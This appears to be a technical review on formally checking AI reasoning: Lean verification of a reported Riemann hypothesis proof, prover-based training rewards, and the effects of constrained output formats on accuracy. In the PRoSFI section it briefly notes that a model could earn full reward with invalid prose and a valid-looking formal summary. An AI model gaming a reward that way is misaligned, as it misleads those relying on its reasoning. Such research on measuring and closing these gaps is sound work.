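In Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that every complex number s where the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, with two exclusions. The first is the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which would otherwise make the statement false. The second is s = 1, where the zeta function has no value but Lean's version must return one. A person can check these few lines against a textbook, but the statement is correct only if Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is also right.

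The library also had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did and that they got the same export file, a record of the raw proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules and found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Compiling doesn't show which theorem the library proves, because a file can define its own term with a familiar name. A theorem labelled "RiemannHypothesis" might concern something else. The community therefore wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two tools, Comparator and con-leche, each confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent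 to the hypothesis. A definition that was accidentally too weak would make those statements hard to derive.

For the remaining criterion, that the proof doesn't exploit a flaw in Lean, the communities ran several checkers on the export file. The file holds the finished proof terms and none of the code that built them, so malicious code in the library couldn't run. This protects against attacks like the one Hulin's bug allowed, but not against every kernel bug. Lean's release notes mention some that survive the export, and the defence against those is to use different checkers.

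| Checker | Reported result |
|---|---|
| nanoda | Accepted the full export in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Accepted the full export in about 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | Passed all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation steps |
| Lean's official kernel | Passed the modules; reports differ on the full export |

The joint statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that, in Sutherland's log as of 22 November, that kernel was still checking the full export. The communities may have relied on a different run.

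Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, each come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that the checker cannot accept a false proof. Kumar's attack had shown the value of such a guarantee. In 2024, Carneiro reported only partial progress towards verifying his own checker in this way. The guarantee still assumes that the compiler and hardware run the checker as written, but a false proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would now have to get past these two checkers as well as the other kernels. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero".

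Reasoning steps in a chain of thought rarely get this treatment. The strongest evidence for Alpöge's theorem is that experts had agreed on its statement before the proof existed. But a system like HERMES has to write a new statement for every step and rely on a model to compare it with the prose, and adding more checkers would not make that comparison more reliable.

On 22 November, the Clay Institute's website still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize.

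## Can formal checks train a model to reason validly?

A checker's verdicts can also serve as rewards during training, which might teach a model to write fewer invalid steps. Ding and colleagues' outcome reward did little to improve validity, and Chen, Zhou and Zhang found a worse version of this problem in formal logic (*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, 2026).

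Researchers trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ProverQA, a set of artificial logic problems. Each problem is a short story made of facts and rules, followed by a statement to judge true or false. Training for right answers raised the model's score on the hard problems from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the share of responses with both a right answer and valid reasoning rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%. About three in four of the trained model's right answers therefore came with invalid reasoning.

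Many of the errors sound reasonable. In one response, the model went from "community-oriented" to "not self-centred" and then to "selfless", skipping the premises that decide the question. In another, the model was told that a man faced adversity and either stayed motivated or pursued his goals, and it concluded that he had overcome the challenge, though this was not in the premises. A guess at a true-or-false question is right half the time, so a right answer is weak evidence of valid reasoning.

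Human verdicts on individual steps are expensive. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common substitute. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. This score measures whether the step is a good place to continue from, not whether it is valid. For example, "12 is even, so 12 is divisible by 4" is a fallacy, but its conclusion is true, so nearly every continuation will reach the right answer and the step will score close to 1.

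### Rewarding a fully verified chain

Chen and colleagues' method, PRoSFI, uses a formal prover instead. The model first reasons in ordinary language and then summarises its steps in a fixed format. Each step has an identifier, a list of the premises or earlier steps it depends on (fewer than five), the rule it applies, and its conclusion as a formula. One problem has these premises, among others:

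- h1: If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
- h3: Hattie has moral courage.
- h4: Everyone who has moral courage stands up for their principles.

The question is whether "Hattie does not gain community respect" is true or false. Simplified, the trained model's summary is:

```
s1            depends on: h3, h4
              rule:       universal instantiation, modus ponens
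              conclusion: stands Hattie

h_goal_false  depends on: h1, s1
              rule:       modus ponens
              conclusion: ¬¬ respect Hattie
```

The last identifier is the label of the option "false". A program then turns each step into a small problem of its own. For s1, the problem in Lean looks like this:

```lean
example (Person : Type) (Hattie : Person) (courage stands : Person → Prop)
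    (h3 : courage Hattie) (h4 : ∀ x, courage x → stands x) :
    stands Hattie := h4 Hattie h3
```

The model writes only the conclusion, and simple Lean tactics, Z3 or Prover9 search for the proof. The check can catch the biscuit fallacy because its hypotheses are the premises that the step lists. The reward procedure doesn't test whether the step names the right rule, and Chen and colleagues found a response by hand that named the wrong one.

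Each response gets one of four rewards:

- 1.0 if the answer is right and every step passes
- 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is correct
- 0 if the format is wrong

Training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares responses to the same problem. The model writes eight responses per problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose all eight have the right answer but only two have fully verified steps. Under an outcome reward, all eight score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. Under PRoSFI, the average reward is 0.475, and the six responses with an unverified step score below it, so training discourages them even though their answers are right.

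The reward is still a single number for the whole response, so the model gets no information about which step failed. A chain with one bad step gets the same 0.3 as a chain with ten. Chen and colleagues mention finer rewards as future work.

### How much more of the reasoning is valid?

The table shows results on ProverQA's hard problems and on Extra, a set of 128 harder problems. "Valid" means the answer was right and a judge found the reasoning valid. All figures are percentages of responses.

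| Training | Right, Hard | Valid, Hard | Right, Extra | Valid, Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Model writes Lean directly | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| PRoSFI | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

PRoSFI more than tripled the share of valid responses on Hard without losing accuracy. On Extra, more than a third of its correct answers still had invalid reasoning.

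The judge was a language model, GPT-OSS-120B. Chen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on ten responses from the outcome-trained model and ten from the PRoSFI model. They agreed with all ten verdicts on the outcome-trained model and found the judge slightly too strict on PRoSFI. They found serious errors in nine of the outcome-trained responses and five of the PRoSFI responses. Twenty responses are too few to estimate the judge's error rate, but the judge's errors alone are unlikely to explain a 54-point gap.

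Different prompts may explain part of the gap between PRoSFI and the outcome-trained model. In the paper's appendix, the outcome-trained model's prompt gives the problem only in words and offers "uncertain" as a third option, while PRoSFI's prompt adds a formula for every premise and offers only true and false. But the outcome-trained model's prompt is also described as formal in the main text. If the appendix is accurate, PRoSFI had an easier version of the problem, and it is impossible to tell from this comparison how much of its advantage came from the reward.

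The prover also checks only the summary, so a model could earn the full reward with bad reasoning in its prose and a good summary. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas may not cover the whole reasoning. Still, their judge's verdicts agreed much more closely with the full reward than with the correctness of the answer.

Asking the model to write its own Lean proofs worked badly. Chen and colleagues kept the same reward scheme and training procedure but had the model write a Lean proof straight after its prose. Only 13.8% of its responses on Hard and 4.4% on Extra earned the full reward. The proofs that compiled usually shrank to a single call to an automatic tactic such as simp, which simplifies a goal using known facts. Such a proof may establish the answer, but it has no steps to compare with those in the model's prose. With so few full rewards, most right answers earned a reward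 of 0.3, and training worked much like training with an outcome reward.

According to the paper's text, accuracy and valid reasoning both fell below the outcome-trained model's, but its table shows this only on Extra. On Hard, both were higher, with valid reasoning up by 11 points.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison between PRoSFI and the outcome reward on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Oliver were a knave, his statement would be false, so Zoey would also be a knave. But her statement would then be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Oliver is a knight, and Zoey, whose statement is false, is a knave.

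They trained on puzzles with three to seven characters and tested on two to eight. The percentages of responses with a right answer and valid reasoning were:

| Characters | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 64.8 | 68.6 | 69.1 | 61.8 | 56.1 | 53.9 | 47.9 |
| PRoSFI | 86.6 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 91.0 | 86.3 | 80.9 |

Both models gave the right answer at least 94% of the time at every puzzle size. Puzzles with eight characters have 256 possible combinations of knights and knaves, so lucky guesses are rare. Even so, about 46% of the outcome-trained model's responses to those puzzles had a right answer but invalid reasoning. Many of these responses may contain a slip that didn't affect the result, or a shortcut that usually works.

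The format also helps after training. With Zhou and colleagues' method, which samples several solutions and keeps a verified one, PRoSFI's share of valid responses rose with the number of samples. The method didn't help the outcome-trained model because the prover couldn't check its prose.

PRoSFI's experiments don't include a version in which a language model grades the steps, so they can't show how much the formal check adds over other process rewards. Grading without formal checks can also improve steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) scored solutions with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. On AIME 2025, judges accepted 60.8% of the base model's steps, 80.8% after training with ordinary rubric rewards, and 85.2% after training with a rubric score for each step. None of that last model's right answers contained a wrong step, though there were only about 14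 of them. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared mixtures of process and outcome rewards in small models. The mixture with 90% process reward had the highest trace validity, but it reached only 0.60 and was tested on only 45 questions.

### Rewards for each Lean tactic

Kim and Yun trained models that write Lean proofs without prose. Rewarding these models for finished proofs already rewards validity, because Lean rejects invalid proofs. The only further benefit of training on verdicts for individual tactics is that the model may learn to find more proofs.

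One experiment used two provers with 7 billion parameters each, STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and 10,000 training theorems. For each theorem, the model wrote four proofs, and Lean had 15 seconds to check each one. Every tactic in a successful proof scored 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error scored −0.05, and tactics from that error on scored −0.1 because later tactics build on a broken proof.

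The method then assigns credit to the model's tokens (the pieces of text it writes one at a time). As in ordinary GRPO, every token gets credit for the whole proof's result relative to the group. The first token of each tactic also gets the tactic's score minus the group's success rate. That token usually names the tactic, so it largely determines what the step will do.

Suppose one of the four proofs succeeds, so the success rate is 0.25. The credits are:

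| Token | Whole-proof credit | Extra credit on the first token of a tactic |
|---|---|---|
| In the successful proof | +1.73 | +0.75 |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 |
| In a failed proof, from the first error on | −0.58 | −0.35 |

A valid tactic in a failed proof is still penalized, only 0.05 less than an invalid one. Tactic verdicts matter more when all four proofs fail, because the whole-proof reward then doesn't distinguish between them.

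The next table shows the percentage of theorems each model proved within 32 or 64 attempts on MiniF2F (competition problems) and ProofNet (university-level problems).

| Model | Benchmark | Attempts | Before training | Whole-proof reward | Whole-proof and tactic rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 32 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| | | 64 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| | ProofNet | 32 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 18.6 |
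| | | 64 | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 32 | 54.9 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| | | 64 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| | ProofNet | 32 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| | | 64 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

Adding tactic rewards improved results by up to 1.4 points over the whole-proof reward, and by about 0.9 on average. The reported standard deviations reach 1 point, so any single comparison is weak evidence, but nearly all comparisons showed an improvement.

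One ablation suggests that Lean's verdicts on individual tactics cause only part of this gain. Kim and Yun gave every tactic in a failed proof the same −0.1, whether or not it was valid, so the extra credit depended only on whether the whole proof succeeded. On MiniF2F, STP-Lean still scored 57.7% with 32 attempts and 58.7% with 64, close to its scores with the full method and above those with the whole-proof reward. On ProofNet, it scored about one point below the full method. Much of the MiniF2F gain seems to come from putting extra credit on the first token of each tactic. Spreading that credit over all the tactic's tokens, or moving it to the last one, worked less well.

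Tactic verdicts don't measure whether a valid step helps the proof, as a failed proof of a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad shows. The problem asks for all functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The model put nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results, and called omega, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers. Omega failed because it can't handle an unknown function. The nine substitutions were all valid, so they avoided the larger penalty, although they didn't advance the proof.

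A learned score might flag such dead ends. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, trained a small model on about 1,800 records scored by experts. It rates a proposed step for its logic, its clarity and how well it fits the current Lean goal. They intend the score to rank candidates before computationally intensive checking, and Lean would still check which proofs are correct.

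### Using Lean to label prose

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier, a language model that labels each step of a proof written in ordinary language as correct or incorrect. The training labels come from Lean, but the finished verifier takes no formal code as input.

One study started with about 17,800 theorem statements. A Claude model wrote a proof of each in a single attempt, without seeing error messages from Lean, and paired every sentence with a Lean step. Lean then checked the steps in order. Steps before the first failure counted as correct, and the failing step and all later ones counted as incorrect. A second model call read the error and decided whether the mathematics or only the Lean code was at fault. If the problem was syntax, the model got one chance to fix the code.

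One theorem claims that for every k of at least 2 and every bound N, some number n greater than N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its own divisors. The model's attempt, shortened, was:

| Step in prose | Lean step | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fix any bound N | `intro N` | Correct |
| Try n = 1 | `use 1` | Correct |
| Split the goal into n > N and the divisibility claim | `constructor` | Correct |
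| Show that 1 is greater than N | `exact absurd rfl (by decide)` | Incorrect |
| The only divisor of 1 is 1, so the sum is 1, which 1 divides | `simp [Nat.divisors_one]` | Incorrect |

The last sentence is true, and it is labeled incorrect only because it follows a failed step. A mathematician would probably blame the second step, since 1 can't exceed every bound, but Lean allows a proof to try any number. The label marks the first step that Lean couldn't justify, which may come after the choice that ruined the proof.

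Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed duplicates, text that gave the labels away, and failures caused by the formal code, where an audit found the steps themselves to be mostly sound. This left 10,634 proofs, 6,370 of them correct, with 152,005 labelled steps. No person labelled any of these steps, whereas PRM800K, a well-known set of labelled solutions to mathematics problems, needed about 800,000 human labels.

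They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with GRPO on this data. On a proof that contains an error, the reward is:

r = 0.7 × (share of correct steps labelled correct) × (share of incorrect steps labelled incorrect) + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right

The two shares are multiplied so the verifier can't score well by giving every step the same label. If steps 5 and 6 of a proof are incorrect and the verifier flags only step 6, its reward is 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. On a fully correct proof, the verifier has to accept every step to earn any reward.

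For comparison, they trained the same model with the same number of updates on PRM800K's human labels. They also trained it to solve problems, with a reward for the final answer. The next table gives each verifier's score on five benchmarks. LeanPRM-Bench has 200 proofs held back from training, and its score is the percentage on which the verifier labels every step correctly. The other benchmarks use different measures, all out of 100.

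| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained on human labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
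| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |

Training on Lean labels beat training on human labels on four of the five benchmarks. A verifier that accepted every step would score 50% on LeanPRM-Bench, because half of the proofs are fully correct. The untrained model scored slightly lower. The model trained with an outcome reward to solve problems improved from 30.0% to 47.5% on its own test questions but got no better at judging proofs.

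Training on Lean labels barely improved the model's score on ProcessBench, while training on human labels added almost nine points. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect this is because the two benchmarks define errors differently. Their labels count a true but unjustified step as incorrect, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. In a separate, longer run, the verifier flagged an earlier step than ProcessBench's annotators did 158 times at one checkpoint and 379 times at a later one. However, the data also changed during that run, and the researchers haven't tested their explanation directly. ProcessBench's short solutions also resemble those in PRM800K, which favours the verifier trained on human labels.

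The small verifier also comes close to four much larger commercial models on LeanPRM-Bench, where it beats Claude Sonnet 5 and nearly matches GPT-5.6 Sol. It roughly matches all four on PRMBench, but trails them by 8 to 13 points on Hard2Verify and by 14 to 19 on IMO-GradingBench, a set of human-graded proofs of olympiad problems. The LeanPRM-Bench result partly reflects practice with the labelling rules, because the same procedure produced the benchmark and the training data. For example, one proof in that benchmark stops right after defining S as the sum of some coefficients, and this last step is labelled incorrect because the proof is unfinished. All four commercial models accepted the step, which is defensible because a definition isn't false.

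Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so they can't tell whether the gains came from Lean's verdicts or from practice on this style of proof.

LeanPRM suggests using verifiers trained on Lean labels as reward models to train provers, but doesn't test this. The closest evidence is a test on IMO-GradingBench, in which a verifier picks one of 16 proofs of the same problem. The verifier trained on Lean labels picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the one trained on human labels and 32.4% for a random choice.

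## Does forcing reasoning into a formal format make models reason worse?

Chen and colleagues got their best results when the model reasoned in prose first and then wrote its formal summary. A stricter design would make the model reason in the formal language from the start, so that a program could check every line. Several studies have found that strict formats lower accuracy, but they disagree about the cause. Most of them used JSON, a text format for exchanging data as named fields.

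### Constrained decoding, one token at a time

At each point in its output, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding applies a filter, called a mask, before the software picks. A developer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines the acceptable outputs. The software gives zero probability to every token that would break the grammar, then scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

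This grammar accepts only whole numbers:

```
number → digit | digit number
digit  → "0" | "1" | "2" | ... | "9"
```

The bar means "or", so a number is either one digit or a digit followed by another number.

Suppose the question is how many vans 14 children need if each van holds 4. The right answer is 4, because nobody can hire 3.5 vans. Say the model starts with "3" 60% of the time and with "4" the rest of the time. After "3", it writes ".5" nine times in ten and otherwise stops. After "4", it stops nine times in ten and otherwise adds "vans". The grammar blocks both additions:

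| Output | Without the grammar | With the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 54% | 0% |
| 4 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 6% | 60% |
| 4 vans | 4% | 0% |

The right answer is slightly more likely than before, but the most likely output is now 3, which is a valid number but the wrong answer. The mask works one token at a time, so it lets the model begin "3.5" and then blocks the decimal point, leaving 3. If only a bare number counts as right, the grammar raises accuracy from 36% to 40%. If "4 vans" also counts, accuracy is 40% with or without the grammar.

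Experiments on formats can change three things, and they often change more than one at once:

- The prompt can ask for a format. This may change what the model writes even if nothing enforces the format.
- The decoder can enforce the format with a mask.
- The grammar can confine the reasoning. The number grammar leaves no room to work out 14 ÷ 4. A JSON object with a text field for reasons before the answer leaves room for almost any prose, while a grammar for typed steps like Perrier's accepts only lines that fit a schema.

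### The first reports of a loss

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely cited report, and it tested five models with several wordings of each prompt. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K when the prompt asked for prose, JSON of any shape, or JSON with specified fields. Nothing enforced the format in these runs.

| Model | Prose | Any JSON | JSON with specified fields |
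|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more, but some of the harm had simpler causes. On a task that asks for the last letter of each word in a list, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse in JSON mode, in which the decoder enforces valid JSON. All its responses put the answer field before the reason field, so it answered before reasoning. On GSM8K, 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON responses failed to parse, which probably explains most of its drop in accuracy to 23.4%. Tam and colleagues say that parsing errors aren't the main cause overall, and for Gemini and GPT-3.5 they were close to zero.

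The format did little harm when the model first answered in prose and then converted its answer to JSON. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode often matched or beat prose. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, lost about three points on GSM8K with a strictly enforced schema and gained three on the last-letter task.

### Why a model needs room to write

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason why some grammars must limit a model. For example, a model might be asked whether a car can get from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. If the grammar accepts only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer with its first token, after a single pass through its layers. The number of layers is fixed, so the model can do only a fixed number of rounds of computation, however large the map. But following a longer route seems to need more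 rounds.

The problems that such a fixed number of rounds can solve form a class called TC⁰. Complexity theorists widely believe that the street problem lies outside this class, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no model with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly in one word for every map.

Writing removes the limit because a model reads its own output, so each token adds another round of computation. The model can list the places it has reached and extend the list on each pass. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, for any computation, some model with a fixed number of layers can carry it out under a grammar of the form "reasoning, then answer", writing one token per step. The proof constructs a special model for each computation, so it doesn't show that a trained model will reason well.

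The limit applies only to grammars with a finite number of possible outputs. Languages for reasoning steps, such as Lean, usually allow any number of steps, so the limit would not explain a loss in such a language.

Their method, also called CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, "<<". The grammar then applies until the closing marker, ">>". They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems with variables in place of numbers, where the answer is a formula. The solver Z3 checks whether the formula is equivalent to the reference answer.

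Across nine open models, CRANE beat free chain of thought by 2 to 10 points (about 5 on average) and a grammar applied from the first token by 3 to 18 points (about 8 on average). With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both alternatives scored 29% and CRANE scored 38%. Part of the gain over free reasoning came from better syntax, since 94% of that model's formulas were valid under CRANE and 82% were valid under free reasoning.

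The same experiment suggests that the mask itself did no harm. Models constrained by a grammar from the first token wrote only about 17 to 36 tokens per answer, so their answers contained almost no reasoning. They scored about a point higher on average than the same models answering without a grammar or chain of thought.

### The request or the decoder?

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They ran six open models on the same prompt, with and without a mask that enforced the format, and compared both with prose. They tested JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles.

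Accuracy averaged 61.5% in prose, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a decoder mask also enforced it. For the prompt that included both the grammar and examples, Lee and colleagues attributed an average loss of 3.9 points to the request for a format and 1.6 points to the mask. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, test and format, and in 36 of those 39 the effect appeared even without the mask.

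Formats probably make reasoning worse by shortening it. Of about 110,000 formatted responses, 71% were shorter than the same model's prose response to the same question, by a median of 162 tokens. Right answers most often became wrong when the format made the response much shorter or much longer.

The decoder's share of the loss varies, though. On competition mathematics in JSON, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points when only asked for the format and 11.0 when a mask also enforced it. GPT-5.4 nano, which is available only through OpenAI's interface, did about as well in XML as in prose until a grammar enforced the XML. Its accuracy on mathematics then fell from 88.9% to 29.5%, because it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating.

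Models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned before formatting. Answering in prose and reformatting in a second call improved accuracy significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and lowered it in 2, though the second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved accuracy in 43 combinations and lowered it in 11.

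### Valid output, wrong answer

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) studied models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In the main experiment, three models answered 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. The prompt asked for JSON, and in some runs the decoder also enforced a schema that allowed only the answer.

Enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Valid outputs with wrong answers rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of the total. As in the vans example, the mask replaced visible formatting errors with well-formed wrong answers.

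The clearest result came from a test in which Qwen2.5-1.5B filled in calendar requests for 200 meetings. Every request was valid with or without an enforced schema, but 91.5% were correct with the prompt alone and only 48.0% with the schema. Of the 104 incorrect requests with the schema, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model wrote 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept.

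In a smaller study, four models answered 26.8% of problems correctly when held to an answer-only schema from the start. They got 36.5% right when the schema included a short field for reasons, and 40.7% when they solved the problem before formatting the answer. Ray recommends "reason free, constrain late", which is also how CRANE works.

### Holding the prompt and the format fixed

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that a mask does no harm in a fair comparison. They hold the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer fixed, and assume that the grammar permits the right answer. At each token of the right answer, let Z be the share of the model's probability that falls on tokens the grammar allows. Then:

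P(right answer with the mask) = P(right answer without it) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by it can't lower the probability. In the van example, the grammar allows everything the model might write first, so Z₁ = 1. After "4" the grammar allows only stopping, so Z₂ = 0.9, and the probability rises to 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.40.

The argument doesn't apply to grammars that restrict the reasoning itself, because they may exclude good reasoning as well as bad. Their effect depends on which they exclude more.

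Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters on tasks including GSM8K and the last-letter task. They distinguish a format constraint, which enforces only the structure, from a validity constraint, which also enforces a known property of the answer. For a list of four names, the validity constraint requires exactly four letters.

The headline gain of 17.4 points comes from Llama 3 8B on that task. When the model reasoned in prose and then answered in JSON, 53.6% of its answers were right. Enforcing the JSON format made no difference, but requiring four letters in the answer raised the score to 71.0%. In one example, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a in its prose but answered "oya", and the constraint recovered the missing letter. Much of the gain comes from fixing copying mistakes like this, since the score was 68.7% with no mask when a larger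 model extracted the answers from Llama's prose in a second call.

They also found a case in which the mask lowered accuracy. The prompt told the model to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the decoder allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Four models scored 6 to 9 points lower than they did with a mask that allowed the requested words.

### Where the studies conflict

Nguyen and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues that reasoning inside JSON often gives worse results than reasoning in prose, and that the prompt is the main cause. They disagree about the mask, largely because they score answers differently. When the format is broken, Lee and colleagues still try to find the answer, while Nguyen and colleagues count the response as wrong, as a program that reads the output would.

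The table shows accuracy with the same request for a format, in per cent, before and after a mask enforced it.

| Test | A right answer in a broken format counts as | Request only | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average | Right | 57.3 | 55.7 |
| Ray, main tasks | Right | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Ray, main tasks, strict scoring | Wrong | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K | Wrong | 0.0 | 86.7 |
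| Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B on GSM8K | Wrong | 85.3 | 88.3 |

Gemma scored zero because almost none of its responses parsed. Two common faults in the study were JSON wrapped in a Markdown code block and JSON after a passage of prose, and neither is evidence of how well a model reasons.

Strict scoring would also change Lee and colleagues' result. Only 55.7% of their models' outputs were in a valid format without a mask, compared with 92.2% with one. If valid outputs were as accurate as the rest, about 32% of responses would be both valid and right without a mask and about 51% with one, so the mask's small loss in accuracy would become a large gain.

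Scoring doesn't explain the lower accuracy in Ray's calendar test, because every output was valid both times. If Nguyen and colleagues are right, a mask that permits every valid request shouldn't have lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B also lost 15.3 points on the main tasks under strict scoring.

One possible explanation is that the decoder accepted a narrower set of outputs than Ray's validity check, for example by fixing the order of the fields or the spacing. The model would then have had to depart from what it would otherwise have written. Ray doesn't identify the cause, but SmolLM2, one of the small models, scored differently depending on which of two serving programs enforced the schema.

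### Does the loss shrink with model size?

Within a model family, larger models tend to lose less. In Lee and colleagues' tests without a mask, OLMo lost 3.5 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.9 at 32 billion, and Qwen3 lost 6.6 points at 8 billion and 5.8 at 32 billion. But SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, lost 3.4 points, less than either Qwen3 model, so the family seems to matter too.

Nguyen and colleagues' results on lists of eight names point the same way, though not smoothly. With a mask in both cases, reasoning inside JSON scored lower than reasoning in prose by these amounts:

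| Model | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 18.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.8 |

Ray's results show no steady trend below 3 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 lost 11.9 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 20.0 at 1.5 billion and 15.3 at 3 billion. SmolLM2 improved, because it did badly when the prompt alone asked for JSON.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly better on average when the prompt asked for a format. GPT-5 nano, an older model, lost 5.2 points. The difference between the two nano models suggests that training matters at least as much as size, but Lee and colleagues can't confirm this because the developers don't publish enough about their models.

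### Formats that carry the logic

JSON and LaTeX only present an answer, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending their findings to formats that encode correctness, such as program code. A language for checkable reasoning is closer to code. Banerjee and colleagues tested something similar with FOLIO, a set of 203 reasoning problems that models had to translate into first-order logic for Prover9. The grammar allowed free reasoning in comments. The figures are percentages of correct translations:

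| Model | Free chain of thought | Grammar throughout | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.7 | 28.1 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0 | 37.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 | 39.4 | 46.3 |

Here, even applying the grammar throughout worked at least as well as free reasoning. With Llama, it raised the share of translations that Prover9 could read from 57% to 86%.

Restricting the reasoning itself is riskier, and researchers have tested it less. Nguyen and colleagues tried only a mild version, forcing the model to begin with "Let's think step by step". On the AIME 2026 competition, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 81.9% to 84.3% and lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%.

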